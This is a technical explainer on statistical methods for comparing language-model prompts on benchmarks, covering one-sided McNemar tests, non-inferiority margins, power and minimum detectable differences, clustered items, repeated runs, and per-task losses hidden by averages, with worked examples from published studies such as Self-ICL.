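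Under ICH E9, an international guideline on statistics in clinical trials, the preferred threshold for a one-sided test is half the usual two-sided level, or 0.025 instead of 0.05. The 16–7 split then fails, while a 17–6 split passes with a one-sided p-value of 0.017, as it would in a two-sided test at 0.05. This threshold makes the one-sided test as strict as the two-sided test, so it no longer saves on sample size. The only remaining difference is that only the two-sided test can detect harm.

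### Prompts can do harm

*Statistical fallacies in orthopedic research* accepts a one-sided test when a treatment cannot do harm, and gives iron supplements for low haemoglobin as an example. Prompts don't meet that condition, because even a cautiously worded prompt can make results worse.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models questions about news events together with passages that sometimes supported a false answer. A baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two conflicted. The Verify prompt told the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but also to base its answer mainly on it. A researcher could reasonably have predicted that checking would reduce false answers.

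On 1,825 questions about events the models could have learned about in training, Verify instead made all five models adopt the false answer more often, by 6 to 53 percentage points. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 976 answers changed to the false one and 6 changed away from it.

The direction varied between models on a set of 902 questions about later events. Lai and Huang used exact two-sided tests for this comparison. The last column below shows the p-values from a one-sided test that looks only for a reduction in false answers:

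| Model | Started giving the false answer | Stopped giving it | Two-sided p | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12 | 116 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 | 133 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 36 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 | 22 | 0.324 | 0.162 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| o4-mini | 123 | 3 | < 0.001 | > 0.999 |

With a one-sided test for benefit, neither GPT-4.1-mini nor o4-mini would show a significant reduction in false answers, even though Verify had almost no net effect on GPT-4.1-mini and raised o4-mini's rate of false answers from 82.3% to 95.6%. Changing the significance threshold would not fix this, because the most harmful results have the largest p-values in such a test.

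As a compromise, Lakens suggests dividing the 5% unequally between the two directions. A researcher might allow a 4% false positive rate in the predicted direction and 1% in the other. With 23 disagreements, a 17–6 split would then count as a gain and a 5–18 split as a loss. The 16–7 split would narrowly miss, since its one-sided p-value of 0.047 is above 0.04. In large samples, this division needs roughly 14% fewer items than an equal one, which is about two thirds of the saving from a one-sided test.

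### What recent papers do

Practice varied in 2026. Several papers used one-sided tests and marked only the improvements in their results tables.

*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) compares ways of passing information between two language models rather than prompts, but the test is the same. Instead of writing text, one model passes on some of the numbers it computed while reading, and a small trained component called an adapter translates them for the other model. The paper compares several versions of a new adapter, LCF, with an older and much larger one, C2C. It uses the exact one-sided McNemar test, with the alternative hypothesis that LCF is better, and marks significant gains with asterisks.

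The version with the narrowest channel, LCF-64, scored 46.17% on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, against 54.00% for C2C. Another version, LCF-128, gained 2.1 points on the same benchmark. The table has no asterisk beside either result, so a missing asterisk can mean an inconclusive gain or a large loss.

The published accuracies are enough to show that the loss is significant. Of the 1,150 questions, C2C answered 621 correctly and LCF-64 answered 531, a difference of 90. Given those totals, the two methods could have disagreed on at most 1,148 questions. In that case, the absolute value of z would be 90/√1,148, or 2.66, and the two-sided p-value would be below 0.01. Fewer disagreements would make the split more lopsided and the p-value smaller. The same calculation shows that LCF-64 was also significantly worse on two of the other three benchmarks. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge in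 their text that LCF-64 underperforms, and suggest that its channel is too narrow.

The choice of test matters less for the reported gains. Most asterisks mark one-sided p-values below 0.01, which would still be significant if doubled for a two-sided test. Only two, both for the widest version, mark p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which might not remain significant.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) similarly uses a one-sided exact test and marks only significant improvements. The paper trains models to notice and correct mistakes partway through a solution, and compares this method with an older one, Step-DPO, on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH (5,000 questions) and GSM8K (1,319). With Llama-3.1-8B, one version of the new method scored 51.0% on MATH, while Step-DPO scored 51.8%. We can't tell from the published accuracies whether that loss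 is significant, and the one-sided test could not have detected it.

The paper leaves out significance tests for two smaller benchmarks, with 385 and 272 questions, on the grounds that the tests would have too little power. Low power makes a test more likely to miss real differences, but a significant result from an exact test is still valid. On the 272-question benchmark, the new method raised one model's score from Step-DPO's 15.8% to 23.9%, or from 43 right answers to 65. Even if the two methods had no right answers in common, the disagreements would split 65–43, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, so that gain would have been significant taken alone.

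*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared several prompting methods on six sets of 200 questions, all with GPT-4o-mini. On each set with a single winner, it used a two-sided test to compare the best configuration with the runner-up. The smallest p-value was 0.219, for a lead of 71.5% to 69.5%. That p-value and a lead of four questions imply that the disagreements split 5–1, so a one-sided test would have given 0.109. A one-sided test would also have been hard to defend, because the best configuration was chosen from the same scores and the direction could not have been fixed in advance.

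### Showing that a prompt does no material harm

Sometimes the aim is to show that a new prompt is not worse. A shorter prompt, for example, costs less to run and would be worth adopting if accuracy stayed about the same. UCLA describes a comparable case, in which a researcher believes a cheaper drug is no less effective than the existing one, and recommends a one-sided test for lower effectiveness. But a non-significant result would not establish the researcher's claim, because a small trial can easily miss a real loss. Similarly, the vaccine trial's p-value of 0.16 means that the trial did not find a significant increase in miscarriages, which does not show that there was none.

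Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the largest loss of accuracy that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis is that the new prompt is worse by at least that much, so the researcher needs evidence to rule it out:

null hypothesis: P_b − P_c ≤ −δ

alternative: P_b − P_c > −δ

*Comparison of alternative approaches for difference, noninferiority, and equivalence testing* sets out the general procedure for a different quantity, the percentiles of a normal distribution. The test measures how far the estimate lies above the boundary, in standard errors, and rejects the null hypothesis if the distance is large enough. For two prompts on the same items, the statistic is

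z = [(b − c)/N + δ] / SE

where SE is the paired standard error of the accuracy difference. At the 0.025 level, z must exceed 1.96. This is the same as requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the gain to lie above −δ. The test is one-sided, but here the single direction fits the decision. The researcher would adopt the shorter prompt whether it was equally accurate or better.

The two questions have different answers in the GPQA comparison. The 95% interval for the gain from real drafts over placeholders ran from −0.2 to 9.3 percentage points. It includes zero, so the real drafts were not significantly better. But with a margin of one point, z is 2.3, so the real drafts are non-inferior.

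Equal scores are not enough to show non-inferiority. Suppose two prompts get the same number of items right on a BIG-Bench Hard task of 250 items, but there are 20 items that only the first gets right and 20 that only the second does. The standard error of the difference is 2.5 points and the 95% confidence interval extends 5 points either way, so the new prompt could still be almost 5 points worse. At the same rate of disagreement, a benchmark would need about 1,540 items for a tie to rule out a loss of 2 points.

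The result also depends on the margin. In the LiveCodeBench comparison, the real drafts won 43 disagreements and lost 76, and the interval runs from −5.2 to −1.1 points. With a margin of six points, they would count as non-inferior even though they were significantly worse. Researchers therefore need to set the margin before seeing the results and justify it by the loss that users could accept. They also need to say which accuracy it applies to, since a small margin on a pooled average does not rule out a much larger loss on one task.

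The same reasoning applies to papers that say a method matches another that needs more resources. Rossi and colleagues conclude that a 13-megabyte version of their adapter "matches or outperforms" the 956-megabyte C2C on all four benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the small adapter led by eight questions out of 1,150, with a one-sided p-value of 0.33. These figures imply that the two methods disagreed on about 250 questions, and that the 95% interval for the adapter's lead in accuracy runs from roughly −2.0 to 3.4 percentage points. The adapter could therefore be about two points less accurate than C2C on such questions, and the paper does not set a margin for deciding whether that counts as a match.

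## How small a gain can a benchmark detect?

The smallest gain a benchmark can reliably detect depends on how many items it has and how often only one of the two prompts gets an item right. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The minimum detectable difference is the true gain at which a test reaches that power, and researchers can estimate it before running any prompts.

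### How many items does a comparison need?

Let ψ be the share of items in the population on which exactly one prompt is right (P_b + P_c), and let δ be the true difference in accuracy (P_b − P_c). The difference score D on a single item has variance ψ − δ², so the standard error of the observed gain on N items is √[(ψ − δ²)/N]. Most prompting gains are only a few points, so δ² is negligible next to ψ and the standard error is close to √(ψ/N).

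The test calls a gain significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gain would clear this threshold only half the time, since chance pushes it down as often as up. Clearing it 80% of the time takes a true gain 0.84 standard errors higher, for a total of 2.80:

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.80 × √(ψ/N)

Solving for the number of items gives

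N ≈ 7.85 × ψ/δ²

In 1987 R. J. Connor published a slightly more exact version. It uses the variance ψ for the significance threshold, because the null hypothesis sets δ to zero, and ψ − δ² for the power:

N = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

For a gain of 8 points and disagreement on 20% of items, the two formulas give 245 and 243 items.

Suppose two prompts disagree on 20% of the items in BIG-Bench Hard. On a single task of 250 items, the standard error is 2.8 points and the minimum detectable difference is 7.9 points. Over the 5,511 pooled items, the minimum detectable difference is 1.7 points. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many items, so detecting a one-point gain would take about 15,700 items. A one-sided test would lower the minimum detectable difference to 7.0 points on a single task and 1.5 points over the pooled items.

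The minimum detectable difference, in percentage points, also changes with the rate of disagreement:

| Items on which the prompts disagree | 250 items | 1,000 items | 5,511 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 7.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 11.2 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

The smallest gain a benchmark can detect therefore varies between comparisons. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) tested several ways of helping models answer questions about long videos. Adding evidence to the prompt changed the outcome on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, while selecting different video frames changed it more often. The paper therefore treats a 3.0-point gain from added evidence as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions.

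Researchers rarely know the disagreement rate in advance, but they can estimate it from a small pilot. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang found across more than 100,000 pairs of models that the variance of D is often close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. This rule of thumb implies disagreement on about 25% of items at 50% accuracy and 9% at 90%. Two prompts for the same model may disagree less. The two prompts for GPT-5-mini on GPQA disagreed on 11.6% of questions, while the rule predicts between 16% and 19%.

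### What a non-significant result on one task means

Suppose a new prompt truly adds three points on every BIG-Bench Hard task, again with 20% disagreement. A test on the pooled items would detect the gain more than 99% of the time, but a test on a single task of 250 items would detect it only 18% of the time. The single-task test would also miss a true loss of five points more than half the time. A non-significant result on one task is therefore weak evidence that the new prompt made no difference there.

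Very small benchmarks can miss even large gains. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents, made paired comparisons on 60 tasks per benchmark. With an exact test, the smallest significant result at that size is six fixed tasks and no broken ones, a gain of 10 points. A method with a true fix rate of 5% that broke no tasks would reach that result in only 7.9% of experiments, and detecting its gain with 80% power would take 157 tasks. If the true fix rate were 10%, the method would reach that result in 56% of experiments.

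*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested different kinds of feedback for models that edit long programs. For one model, changing the wording had an estimated effect of 27.6 points, below the minimum detectable difference of 34.9 points. The paper concludes that the experiment could neither show nor rule out an effect of that size, and it reports such results as estimates with intervals.

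*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends that researchers state the detectable difference when they compare a model with a compressed version of itself. Researchers who find no significant change can also report how large a change the data still allow.

### Significant results can exaggerate the gain

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the 250-item example, an observed gain has to be at least 5.6 points to be significant. If the true gain is three points, every significant gain overstates it by a factor of almost two or more. If the true gain is one point, about one in six significant results shows a loss.

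Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warned about this problem before most of the research on prompting methods. They studied models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and estimated the minimum detectable improvement over the best model at the time. These are four of the tests:

| Test | Items | Minimum detectable gain | Average gain in papers that claimed a record |
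|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was well below what could be reliably detected. Most of the papers reported no significance test on these data. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant.

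They calculated power by simulation, which also works for scores with no simple formula. The researcher assumes a true difference in accuracy and a rate of agreement, and the computer generates thousands of simulated sets of results. Power is the share of these sets in which McNemar's test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

### Small benchmarks

The formulas above assume that the observed gain is normally distributed. The central limit theorem justifies this assumption for large samples. Miller relied on the theorem in 2024 when he urged researchers to publish error bars with benchmark scores and to check statistical power before running an evaluation.

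In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accepted the need for error bars but argued that those based on the central limit theorem are too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated models whose true accuracy they knew and found that, with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious when a model gets every item right, because the standard error is then zero. A model with 20 right answers out of 20 appears to have an accuracy of exactly 100%, whereas the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

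Each sub-task of a large suite can be counted as a small benchmark, because items from different sub-tasks do not come from the same population. In a paired comparison, the effective sample is even smaller, because only the items on which the two methods disagree affect the result. If the methods disagree on 10% of a 250-item task, the result depends on about 25 items.

In Arawjo's simulations, Bonett and Price's adjusted interval was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* offers for paired right-or-wrong scores. It was also much faster to compute, and the Bayesian method got worse above about 125 items.

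### How many leaderboard gaps are large enough?

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Anany Kotawala asked whether public leaderboards have enough items to detect the gaps they display. He calculated N*, the number of items needed for 80% power to detect a true gap as large as the observed one, and called a pair of models unresolved if the benchmark had fewer than N* items.

In one analysis of the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons among five models on four benchmarks were unresolved. These included all seven gaps of two points or less and four of the ten gaps between two and five points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. Among the ten best models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were unresolved, even with 12,032 items.

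To check the formula, Kotawala took three resolved pairs and repeatedly drew N* items at random from the real results. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws, close to the predicted 80%. A formula for independent samples, which ignores the pairing, required a median of 2.15 times as many items for the same 40 comparisons.

A gap can be statistically significant and still count as unresolved. The 0.46-point gap between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag was borderline, with a p-value of 0.049 or 0.054 depending on the test, but reliably detecting a gap of that size would take 20,255 items, about twice as many as the benchmark has. Two neighbouring models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard were 0.86 points apart, a clearly significant gap (p = 0.007), but the pair still counted as unresolved because N*, the number of items needed to detect the gap reliably, was 13,086.

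N* depends on the observed gap, so a pair is resolved only if its gap is at least 2.80 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 or less. As Kotawala acknowledges, N* for a single pair therefore gives no information beyond the p-value. The count of 11 out of 40 shows how many gaps fail a stricter significance threshold. It does not show that the leaderboard had low power to detect the true differences, which are unknown.

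Researchers sometimes make a related mistake after a non-significant result by calculating the power to detect the gain they observed. For the two prompts on GPQA, the observed gain of 4.5 points gives a power of about 47%. This figure only restates the p-value, because a result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and a result with a higher p-value has less. It can't show whether the study was large enough to detect a gain that matters. Card and colleagues advise against the calculation, and Kotawala cites a 2001 critique of it by the statisticians John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey. Kotawala presents N* as a guide to how large a benchmark should be, and does not use it to argue that a ranking is true or false. When planning a study, it is safer to calculate power for the smallest gain that would matter in practice, chosen before seeing the results. Afterwards, a confidence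 interval shows which gains remain plausible.

Kotawala also found that some sample-size calculators make it easy to halve the required number of items by accident. In his example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between the two sets of scores, the correct number is 1,028. Three of the five formulas and tools he examined gave 736 for independent samples, which includes the variance of only one set of scores. A user who then multiplies by 1 − 0.30 to account for pairing gets 515. Users can check a calculator by entering the same accuracies. One that includes both variances returns about 1,471 per group, and multiplying by 0.70 gives roughly the right answer.

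### Items that come in groups

All these calculations assume independent items, but many benchmarks contain clusters of related items, such as several questions about one passage.

The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of items in a cluster, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar the difference scores are within a cluster. The ICC is 0 if scores in the same cluster are no more alike than scores from different clusters, and 1 if they are identical. Clustering multiplies the required number of items by the design effect, and the minimum detectable difference by the square root of the design effect.

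Even a weak correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects with about 859 items each. The models ranked fourth and fifth on the leaderboard were 6.6 points apart. If the items were independent, 433 would have been enough to detect that gap. The ICC for this pair was only 0.036, but with clusters this large it caused the 31.5-fold increase in variance mentioned earlier and raised the requirement to 13,621 items, more than the whole benchmark contains. With this correction, six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were unresolved, instead of four.

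The number of unresolved pairs depends on how the researcher defines a cluster. Splitting each subject in half gave five, while grouping items by difficulty gave nine. Whether subjects should count as clusters at all depends on the claim. The correction is unnecessary for a claim about questions from these same 14 subjects, because the subjects are fixed, but for a claim about academic questions in general, the subjects are a small sample.

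The 1.7-point figure for BIG-Bench Hard also treats the 23 tasks as fixed. If they were treated as a sample from a wider population of tasks, an ICC of just 0.01 would give a design effect of 3.4 and raise the minimum detectable difference to 3.1 points.

Related questions about a shared passage are a clearer case. Miller measured the effect on the error bars of single models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one for independent questions. On MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it was almost twice as large. For a comparison of two prompts, he adds up the deviations of D from its average within each cluster, squares each total and sums the squares:

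clustered SE = √[Σ (cluster's total deviation)²] / N

The formula sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so a cluster that consistently favours one prompt increases the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that this formula, too, is unreliable with few clusters.

Rewording questions also creates clusters. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions to test whether further training had changed a model's behaviour. He counted only the 30 questions as independent, not the 180 prompts.

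### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

The total variance of a benchmark score has two parts, which Wang calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Running the model K times on each question and averaging the scores reduces only the prediction noise.

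For two prompts, let V_q be the variance of the true gain from question to question, and let V_a be the sum of the two prompts' answer variances. The variance of the observed gain is then

(V_q + V_a/K) / N

Wang works through an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
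|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The last column shows how large an observed difference must be to be statistically significant. The true difference must be about 1.4 times that size for the test to have 80% power.

Pairing alone or averaging alone reduces the threshold from 11 points to 8, but together they reduce it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes most of the variation in question difficulty but not the randomness of the answers, since the two models' random errors are independent. Most of the noise left after pairing comes from that randomness, which averaging removes.

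The benefit is smaller for a single model's accuracy. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Averaging could help more in Wang's paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers to each, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, he compared two training runs that started from the same model, and the ratio was only about a sixth. Averaging scores over five consecutive stages of training raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors, which was not significant, to 3.5, which clearly was.

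Miller advises against turning off random word choice by setting the model's temperature to zero, unless zero is the setting of interest. At zero, the model always gets a true-or-false question right if it previously had a 60% chance of doing so, and always gets it wrong if it had a 40% chance. This makes differences between questions more extreme, and adding runs can't average them out. In one of his examples, the change triples the smallest variance that averaging could achieve.

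### Testing with several answers per item

When the model answers each item several times under each prompt, the item remains the independent unit, so the researcher averages each prompt's scores on an item before comparing the prompts. This gives one difference per item, usually a fraction. McNemar's test no longer applies, so the researcher uses a test for graded scores.

When the bootstrap draws an item, it includes all of that item's runs from both prompts. The job-search company Indeed tested this method and several alternatives in 2026, using simulated data with a true accuracy of 70%. With 200 items and five runs per item, the method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time and were less than half as wide as with one run per item. Drawing only one run for each selected item made the intervals twice as wide as necessary.

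Intervals based on a majority vote among the runs never contained the true accuracy, because voting changes the quantity being measured. If a model is right 70% of the time on every two-choice question, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time. Voting makes sense only if users will also receive the majority answer.

Indeed then compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers for five models on the mathematics and biology questions of MMLU-Pro, with five runs of each prompt. These are three of the ten comparisons:

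| Model and subject | Gain from chain of thought | 95% interval | Interval width relative to one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, mathematics | 42.3 points | 39.3 to 45.1 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B, biology | −17.4 points | −19.9 to −14.8 | 69% |
| Qwen 3 8B, mathematics | −1.0 points | −1.6 to −0.4 | 46% |

Repeated runs hardly narrowed Gemma's interval, because chain of thought helped on largely the same questions every time. For Qwen, most of the disagreement came from random variation between runs, and averaging the runs more than halved the width of its interval. Llama's loss was partly due to marking, because 31% of its chain-of-thought answers were in the wrong format, compared with 2% of its direct answers.

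Wang's results for pairs of models therefore don't guarantee that averaging will help as much with prompts. Two similar models may differ mainly by chance on each question, whereas a new prompt can consistently fix some questions and break others. Averaging doesn't reduce this variation in the true gain, which is V_q. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* found a similarly wide range in how much repeated runs help. It ran each task 13 times, but those runs contained only as much information as 1.05 to 5.4 independent runs, depending on the model and the outcome.

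On a 250-item task with 20% disagreement, the minimum detectable difference is 7.9 points with one answer per item. If half the variance comes from differences between items, five answers per item reduce the minimum to 6.1 points, and more answers can't reduce it below 5.6. If a tenth of the variance comes from differences between items, five answers per item reduce the minimum to 4.2 points, and the limit is 2.5.

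For a fixed number of model calls, new items are always at least as useful as repeated answers, because they reduce both kinds of noise. Repeats are worthwhile when a benchmark has no more items or when new ones are expensive to write. A suggested starting point is three to five runs, which is enough to estimate how much further runs would help.

With enough runs, even a trivial gain can become statistically significant. Wang imagines two models, one with a 60% chance of answering any true-or-false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. Repeated answers would eventually show that the second is better, although a majority vote over enough answers would bring both close to 100%.

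## How can an average gain hide tasks that got worse?

The average gain over a benchmark suite is a weighted sum of the gains and losses on its tasks, so gains on some tasks can hide a large loss on another. McNemar's test on the pooled items can't reveal the loss either, because it uses only the totals of b and c over all tasks. The Self-ICL paper's main results contain a clear example.

### Self-ICL and Temporal Sequences

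In Self-ICL, the model writes and answers three examples of its own before it answers the test question. The prompt for writing them specifies "new", "diverse" and "creative" questions, because a model tends to copy the answer from an example that closely resembles the test question.

Chen and colleagues found that Self-ICL raised the pooled average of InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) from 50.81% to 53.93%, a gain they marked as significant at the 0.05 level on a one-sided McNemar's test. Accuracy rose on 18 tasks and fell on 5. Four of the losses were below 4 points, but accuracy fell from 57.6% to 35.6% on Temporal Sequences, where the model reads a person's schedule and works out when they could have visited a certain place.

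The paper gives every task's score and the 18–5 tally, so readers can find the loss. But it tests only the average for significance, and it describes "consistent trends" in favour of Self-ICL without discussing Temporal Sequences.

Ordinary few-shot prompting with three real examples scored 39.2% on this task, also far below direct prompting. The loss may therefore have come from giving InstructGPT examples at all, rather than from flaws in the ones it wrote. Adding step-by-step reasoning to both methods reduced the loss to 12.8 points.

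### Bounding the test from published accuracies

Chen and colleagues do not report b and c for any comparison, even in their appendix, but the reported accuracies still limit the possible results of McNemar's test. Multiplying each accuracy by the number of items gives the number of right answers. All the Self-ICL counts below come from this calculation, not from the paper.

Suppose the baseline gets x of N items right and the new prompt gets y right. The number of disagreements, n = b + c, must be at least the difference between x and y. It is largest when the prompts have as few outcomes in common as possible:

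largest n = min(x + y, 2N − x − y)

If x + y is at most N, the two prompts might share no right answers, in which case every right answer is a disagreement. If x + y is larger than N, they must share some right answers but might share no wrong ones, in which case every wrong answer is a disagreement.

The accuracies determine b − c = y − x, so z = (y − x)/√n is closest to zero when n is largest. If the result is significant at the largest possible n, it is also significant at the true n. Otherwise, the accuracies alone usually aren't enough to tell whether it is significant.

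On Temporal Sequences, direct prompting got 144 of 250 items right and Self-ICL got 89, a net loss of 55. The two prompts could have disagreed on at most 144 + 89 = 233 items, so McNemar's z is at least 55/√233 ≈ 3.6 in absolute value, and the two-sided p-value is at most about 0.0003. Multiplying that by 23, to correct for choosing the worst of 23 tasks, still gives only about 0.007.

These are the three largest gains and all five losses:

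| Task | Direct prompting right | Self-ICL right | Change | Most possible disagreements | Smallest possible size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | 123 | 170 | +47 | 207 | 3.27 |
| Ruin Names | 136 | 166 | +30 | 198 | 2.13 |
| Movie Recommendation | 159 | 188 | +29 | 153 | 2.34 |
| Formal Fallacies | 140 | 138 | −2 | 222 | 0.13 |
| Logical Deduction (five objects) | 103 | 101 | −2 | 204 | 0.14 |
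| Sports Understanding | 169 | 164 | −5 | 167 | 0.39 |
| Logical Deduction (seven objects) | 109 | 100 | −9 | 209 | 0.62 |
| Temporal Sequences | 144 | 89 | −55 | 233 | 3.60 |

Tested individually, the three gains and the loss on Temporal Sequences are certain to be significant. The four smaller losses could easily be noise. If Self-ICL truly added 3.1 points on every task and the prompts disagreed on 20% of items, about three of the 23 tasks would show a loss by chance. The loss on Temporal Sequences is too large to be explained by chance, because it is more than four standard errors below a 3.1-point gain even at the highest possible disagreement.

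The same bound works for the pooled gain of 172 items. Based on the two pooled scores alone, the prompts could have disagreed on up to 5,250 of the 5,511 items. Adding up the largest disagreement that each task's scores allow gives a tighter limit of 4,018. The smallest possible z is therefore 172/√4,018 = 2.7, with a two-sided p-value of 0.007. The main result would have been significant on a two-sided test too, at least as a claim about questions from these 23 tasks. The loss on Temporal Sequences is also statistically significant.

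### The same method on other models

Chen and colleagues also tested Self-ICL on GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) and text-bison-001, a version of Google's PaLM 2. They marked both average gains as significant.

| Model | Average gain | Tasks up / tied / down | Items gained on tasks that rose | Items lost on tasks that fell | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 3.12 points | 18 / 0 / 5 | 245 | 73 | Temporal Sequences, 22.00 points |
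| GPT-3.5 | 1.20 points | 13 / 0 / 10 | 223 | 157 | Causal Judgement, 29.95 points |
| text-bison-001 | 1.05 points | 11 / 2 / 10 | 102 | 48 | Web of Lies, 6.80 points |

The net gain for GPT-3.5 was 66 items. For that gain to be significant, the two prompts must have disagreed on at most about 1,600 items on a one-sided test, or about 1,130 (20.5% of the suite) on a two-sided test. The task scores show only that they disagreed on at least 380, so the result may be significant only because the test was one-sided.

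The loss on Causal Judgement is statistically significant. GPT-3.5 got 79 of the 187 questions right with direct prompting and 23 with Self-ICL, so z is at least 5.5 in size. But these are yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would get about half of them right. A score of 12.3% suggests that the marking procedure didn't recognise the form of many replies, which fits the paper's suggested explanation that GPT-3.5 didn't follow formatting instructions. The largest gain, 23.2 points, was on Web of Lies, another yes-or-no task, where the score rose from only 15.2% with direct prompting to 38.4% with Self-ICL. This gain may also reflect a change in format more than better reasoning.

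The scores for text-bison-001 can't come from all 5,511 items. On Ruin Names, for example, 30.81% and 26.16% match 53 and 45 right answers out of 172 items, but the task has 250. The same calculation for every task gives 5,122 items in total, with 1,935 right answers for direct prompting and 1,989 for Self-ICL. These totals reproduce both published averages exactly. About 7% of the items are therefore missing, and the paper gives no reason.

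The tasks that got worse varied from model to model. Scores on Temporal Sequences rose by 12 points with GPT-3.5 and by 2 with text-bison-001. Only two tasks, Formal Fallacies and Sports Understanding, got worse on all three models, and six improved on all three. It would be misleading to say that Self-ICL harms questions about schedules in general, or that it helps on every task.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DAWN-ICL*, used Self-ICL as a baseline for a method of their own, which reuses earlier test questions and the model's answers to them as examples. On the same 23 tasks, Self-ICL had a lower pooled average than direct prompting on five of seven models. They published task scores for four of the seven:

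| Model | Average, direct | Average, Self-ICL | Temporal Sequences, direct | Temporal Sequences, Self-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.32% | 36.65% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.99% | 47.63% | 17.6% | 22.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.76% | 39.48% | 21.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.30% | 51.97% | 27.6% | 74.0% |

GPT-4o-mini gained most on Temporal Sequences, by 46.4 points. Real examples also raised its score there, to 77.6%, although both real and invented examples had lowered InstructGPT's score on the same task. An average loss can also hide gains. Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.7 points on average but improved on eight tasks. It lost 30.4 points on Movie Recommendation, one of Self-ICL's three best tasks on InstructGPT. Tang and colleagues attribute the poor averages to the models' limited ability to write good examples.

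Other prompts show similar reversals between models. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined four automatically optimised prompts that had significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the group of examples where the model had initially done worst. On Qwen3-235B, two of the prompts lowered accuracy, a third lowered it significantly and the fourth produced no gain.

### How a 22-point loss becomes one point

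Let N_t be the number of items in task t, N the total, and d_t the difference in accuracy on that task. The pooled difference is

pooled difference = Σ (N_t/N) × d_t

Temporal Sequences has 250 of the 5,511 items, so its weight N_t/N is 4.5% and its 22-point loss lowered the average by only 1.0 point. Without that task, the average gain would have been 4.3 points instead of 3.1. Even if Self-ICL had got every Temporal Sequences question wrong, the average would still have risen by 1.5 points.

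The task average is the same kind of sum, with a weight of 1/T for each of T tasks, so it can hide losses just as well. The two averages can also move in opposite directions, as they did in the earlier invented example and do in two of GPT-3.5's actual tasks. Self-ICL lost 56 of the 187 items in Causal Judgement and gained 58 of the 250 in Web of Lies. Over these two tasks alone, the pooled average rises by 0.5 points, because two more answers are right, but the task average falls by 3.4 points. Over the whole suite, both averages rise for GPT-3.5, by 1.20 points pooled and 0.86 by task.

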